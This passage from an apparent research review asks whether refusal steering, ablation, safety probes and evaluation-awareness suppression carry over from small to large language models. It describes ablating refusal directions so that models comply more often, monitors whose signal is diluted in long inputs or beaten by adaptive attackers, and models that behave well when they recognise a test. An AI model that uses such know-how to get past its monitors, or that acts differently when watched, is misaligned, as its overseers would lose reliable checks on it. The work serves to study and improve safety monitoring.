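- When the model wrote new reasoning while steered, it reversed nearly all of them.
- When an unsteered model received that new reasoning, about half of the refusals still disappeared.

The researchers conclude that the activations and the written reasoning both carry the refusal. The last condition supports this best, because only the text changed. They also claim that the reasoning actively rebuilds the refusal signal, which goes beyond the evidence. The original reasoning came from a run that ended in refusal, and a model may simply tend to give an answer consistent with the text before it. Removing the reasoning also puts the model in a situation its training did not prepare it for.

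Every condition in this experiment used the same weights, so the text of the reasoning can change how well steering works without any change in scale. The experiment does not show the effect of *training* a model to reason, because it did not include an ordinary chat model built from the same 8B base.

A broader study found a compatible result but cannot separate the effect of reasoning from that of model size. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) examined four reasoning models with 7 to 20 billion parameters. They generated five chains of thought for each request and five answers for each chain. The answers varied much less when the chain was fixed. Ablating a refusal direction made all four models comply more often, though the method worked less reliably than in chat models and typically lowered scores on reasoning tests by 5% to 30%.

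Arditi and colleagues found almost no drop in scores on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Small damage is more likely to matter in long reasoning, because a mistake at any step can ruin the answer. If an intervention caused a fatal mistake in one step out of a thousand, only 0.1% of single-step answers would fail, but about 10% of 100-step solutions would.

Searching for stock phrases, the usual way to count refusals, may not work well on reasoning models either. Yang and colleagues found that, on 50 hand-classified responses, this method recognised only 36% of the refusals, while a purpose-built classifier recognised 84%. A team that reused the phrase list from an earlier chat-model study would record many refusals as compliance, and might wrongly conclude that a larger model had become easier to manipulate.

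### Mixture-of-experts models

In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer has several MLPs, called experts, instead of one, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. The chosen experts all add their output to the same residual stream, so there is no obvious reason why intervening on a direction in that stream should stop working.

Refusal steering still works in the mixture-of-experts models tested so far. Marbut, Wheeler and Olson (2026), in *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, found a refusal direction that controls behaviour in three open models with at most about 47 billion parameters. They then computed separate directions from the output of individual experts. The best single expert gave about three quarters of the full direction's effect when chosen from anywhere in the network, but only about half when chosen from the layer and token where the full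 direction worked best. Part of that gap may come from the wider search, which had many more candidates.

The study also gives reason for caution about monitoring a model through its router. The router chooses some experts more often for harmful requests than for harmless ones, and earlier researchers called these safety experts. But they were not reliably the experts whose output gave effective refusal directions.

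All three models are mixtures of experts, so the study cannot separate the effect of the architecture from that of size or training. For probes, a rough comparison at fixed size is possible. In the Gemma 4 family, Wu and Wei's probe had an error of 0.071 on a mixture-of-experts model that has 26 billion parameters and uses 4 billion for each token. The curve for the family's dense models gives an error of 0.056 at 26 billion parameters and 0.131 at 4 billion. The mixture is therefore somewhat harder to probe than a dense model of the same total size, as it was in Qwen3.5.

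This makes the trillion-parameter projection less definite. With the Qwen2.5 constants for truth judgement, the law predicts an error of 0.032 if we count all 1.1 trillion parameters of Amazon's Ergo, and 0.062 if we count only the 55 billion it uses for each token.

Some safety methods apply only to mixture-of-experts models. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) proposes moving hazardous knowledge into particular experts, which a developer can then remove. In three models, scores on a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology fell from about 80% to between 30% and 34%, where guessing would give 25%. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by 4 to 6 points. The method changes the network itself instead of its activations, and it cannot be tested on a small dense model, which has no experts to remove.

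### Training and agentic use

Researchers have tested the effect of post-training at a fixed model size more thoroughly than the other differences, mainly with the Olmo 3 checkpoints. In Wu and Wei's experiments with a million labels, post-training reduced the probe error from 0.111 to 0.096 in the 7B model and from 0.072 to 0.062 in the 32B model. Nearly all the improvement came from the first stage, fine-tuning on example answers. The Qwen2.5 chat models had 0.60 to 0.87 times the error of the base models. But after post-training, two later 27B Qwen models had errors slightly above the curve for base models.

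How far training has progressed has a larger effect. After 15,000 training steps, even the 32B Olmo model, with an error of 0.177, was harder to read than the finished 7B model.

These checkpoints differ in the kind of training they have had, so they do not show the effect of extending safety training with everything else unchanged. Heidari and colleagues' steering results for Olmo 3 have the same limitation. This limitation matters most for interventions on refusal, because in Labunets' experiments the geometry of refusal depended on the training examples.

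In agentic use, a model carries out a task over many steps with tools, so its context may contain an hour of earlier work, whole web pages and the output of programs. Kramár and colleagues tested one aspect of this, longer input, while holding model size constant. They trained probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash with short inputs and applied them to long ones, and the standard probes failed to generalise.

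A linear probe that averages its scores over all tokens can miss harmful text in a long input. Suppose harmful text scores 5 at each token and harmless text scores 0. An input with 20 harmful tokens out of 100 has an average of 1. If the same 20 tokens appear in a 10,000-token document, the average falls to 0.01. The researchers' new designs prevent this dilution by taking the highest score from a single token or a short window of tokens.

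They found that the probes needed varied training data as well as the right design. Even the improved probes did little to stop attackers who adapt to them. The work covers long inputs and multi-turn conversations, but the probes monitor only what users send, not the model's actions. None of the studies discussed here compares the same model on the same task as a chatbot and as an agent, so it is unknown how agentic use affects steering or ablation when model size is fixed.

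### Statistical traps

Some false trends come from the analysis and would appear even if the models were identical in every relevant way.

Studies with few model sizes can easily find a trend by chance. If size had no effect and the results were random, three models would still show a steady rise or fall one time in three, and seven models would do so one time in 2,520. Fitting more sizes also improves forecasts. Wu and Wei predicted the next Qwen2.5 model's error to within 0.02 in 7 of 12 cases after fitting three sizes, and in 10 of 12 after fitting six.

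Choosing the best layer on the same prompts used for the final score inflates that score more in deeper models, because they have more layers to choose from. If all layers were equally good and their measurement errors were independent with a standard deviation of 0.024, luck would add about 0.047 to the best layer's AUROC in a 24-layer model and 0.058 in an 80-layer model.

Probing a fixed layer, such as the last, can greatly overstate how much probes improve with model size. Wu and Wei compared every layer of the seven Qwen2.5 models on truth judgement. Using the last layer instead of the best one raised the error by 0.084 at 0.5B parameters but by only 0.018 at 72B.

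More encouragingly, the best layer in the same comparison was 64% to 80% of the way through the network at every size. In the same model family, Manek's probes for evaluation awareness peaked at almost any depth. Wu and Wei had far more test examples, and their probes did little better than guessing at the first layer, so vocabulary alone was not enough to identify the answer, whereas it probably was in Manek's test. Relative depth may therefore transfer across model sizes better than the evaluation-awareness studies suggest, at least for a probe that measures what it is supposed to.

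Steering strength can also create or hide a difference. In McKenzie and colleagues' main experiment, which calibrated the strength for each SAE feature, the restart rate in Llama 3.3 70B was 7.4%. When they applied one strength to all features, the rate never exceeded 2.7%, because the same strength turned some answers into gibberish and barely affected others. The 2.7% figure is imprecise because it comes from only about six restarts, but a study without calibration would still have found much less resistance in the same model.

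Improvement is hard to see when a metric is near its maximum. If a probe's error (1 − AUROC) halves with each larger model, from 0.08 to 0.04, 0.02 and 0.01, its AUROC rises from 0.92 to 0.96, 0.98 and 0.99. On a chart with a linear axis, this looks like a plateau. Kumar's main deception dataset is an extreme case, with near-perfect scores even at 1B parameters.

Finally, in a comparison across model families, a difference between developers can look like an effect of size. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) reports that steering towards refusal had the strongest effect in Llama models, a moderate one in Qwen and a smaller one in Gemma. Results from a small Llama and a large Gemma would therefore suggest that larger models are harder to steer. Correcting for family is not simple, because which family is affected most can depend on the method. In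 the tests of removing hazardous knowledge, an existing method labelled GD lowered the biology score from 83% to 81% in Qwen3.5 and from 79% to 29% in Gemma 4. Another, labelled PDU, lowered it to 48% in Qwen3.5 but only to 69% in Gemma 4.

### What a wrong extrapolation costs

A developer that trusts a monitor outside the conditions it was tested in may not notice when it fails. Suppose a probe raises an alarm whenever any token scores above a threshold, and one harmless token in 100,000 does so by chance. The probe gives a false alarm on 1% of inputs with 1,000 tokens, which a review team might accept. On inputs with 100,000 tokens, the false alarm rate rises to 63%. The team would have to raise the threshold, and the probe would miss some harmful requests that it used to catch.

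Google DeepMind let the probe decide only the clear cases and had a language model check the uncertain ones, about 8% of the total. This combination made fewer errors than either the probe or the language model alone, although the error bars were wide. It also limits the harm from a bad extrapolation, provided that the probe's mistakes fall among the cases it treats as uncertain.

Steered evaluations can lead a developer to the wrong conclusion about a model. Suppose a developer suppresses evaluation awareness in a frontier model using a steering strength that worked in a small one. If the strength is too low, the model still recognises the test and behaves well, and the developer may conclude that its good behaviour does not depend on being tested. If the strength is too high, the model becomes impaired and may help with misuse because it no longer notices the signs of misuse. The developer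 would then look for a hidden disposition that does not exist. A badly impaired model can also pass a blackmail test only because it cannot carry out a plan.

In Anthropic's tests of Opus 4.8, one control vector reduced the model's talk of tests about as much as the real vectors did, which shows that this is a practical problem in frontier models.

Other harms come from side effects that small models do not show. A team that developed a steering method on Llama 3.1 8B would hardly ever have seen the steered model correct its answer, and would have had no reason to check for this before using the method on the 70B model. Rare effects are easy to miss even in tests on the model that will be used. If steering causes a serious error in one response out of a thousand, a test of 500 responses has a 61% chance of finding none. A service that produces a million responses a day would then produce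 about a thousand such errors daily.

A wrong extrapolation can also lead researchers to abandon a useful method that failed on a larger model only because a team reused the layer and intervention strength chosen for the small one.

### A test that could fail

To find out whether an intervention extrapolates, researchers need to predict a result they have not yet seen. Suppose a team wants to use the 1B, 4B and 12B Gemma 3 models to predict whether steering against evaluation awareness will work in the 27B model. A sound test would go as follows.

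1. Choose prompts that a probe cannot sort by vocabulary. If a probe on the first layer does much better than guessing, the prompts need more work. The behaviour should also have room to rise and fall in every model.
2. In each of the three small models, choose the layer and strength on one set of prompts and measure the effect on another. State the strength relative to the length of the activations, and list all the layers that do about as well as the best one.
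3. Put at least 20 random vectors through the same search. If the real vector were no better than random, it would beat all 20 by chance one time in 21. The random vectors must have the same choice of layers and strengths, or the real one will win partly through selection.
4. Measure lost ability with several tests, including long reasoning problems. In Gemma 4, the GD method for removing hazardous knowledge cost less than 4 points on general knowledge but 31 points on school mathematics.
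5. Write down the predictions for the 27B model, with a range for each and a statement of what would count as failure. Include the simple prediction that it will behave exactly like the 12B model.
6. Repeat the search for layer and strength in the 27B model, measure the result on new prompts, and compare it with the predictions.

The team should predict the effect twice, once for the 12B model's settings reused unchanged and once for settings tuned to the 27B model. If only the second prediction comes true, the method transfers but its settings do not, which is still useful to know. If neither does, that is evidence that the larger model differs in some way, and the random vectors and ability tests help to show whether the intervention had too little effect or damaged the model's abilities.

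A single correct prediction is weak evidence, especially when it comes from three small models. Even with 72 predictions of the next model's error, many of which shared models or data, Wu and Wei could not estimate their law's advantage precisely. It beat the assumption of no change by 24 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 8 to 39. Steering studies would need to repeat the test across several behaviours and model families to support a comparable claim.

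Outsiders can test predictions only up to a developer's largest open model, but a company that has trained smaller versions of its frontier model could continue the tests up to the frontier model itself. It could publish the predictions, the results and the ratio between the model sizes without disclosing how large any of the models is. These results would also be the most direct evidence on the analog-model proposal, since they would show how often a fix that works in a smaller version still works in the frontier model.
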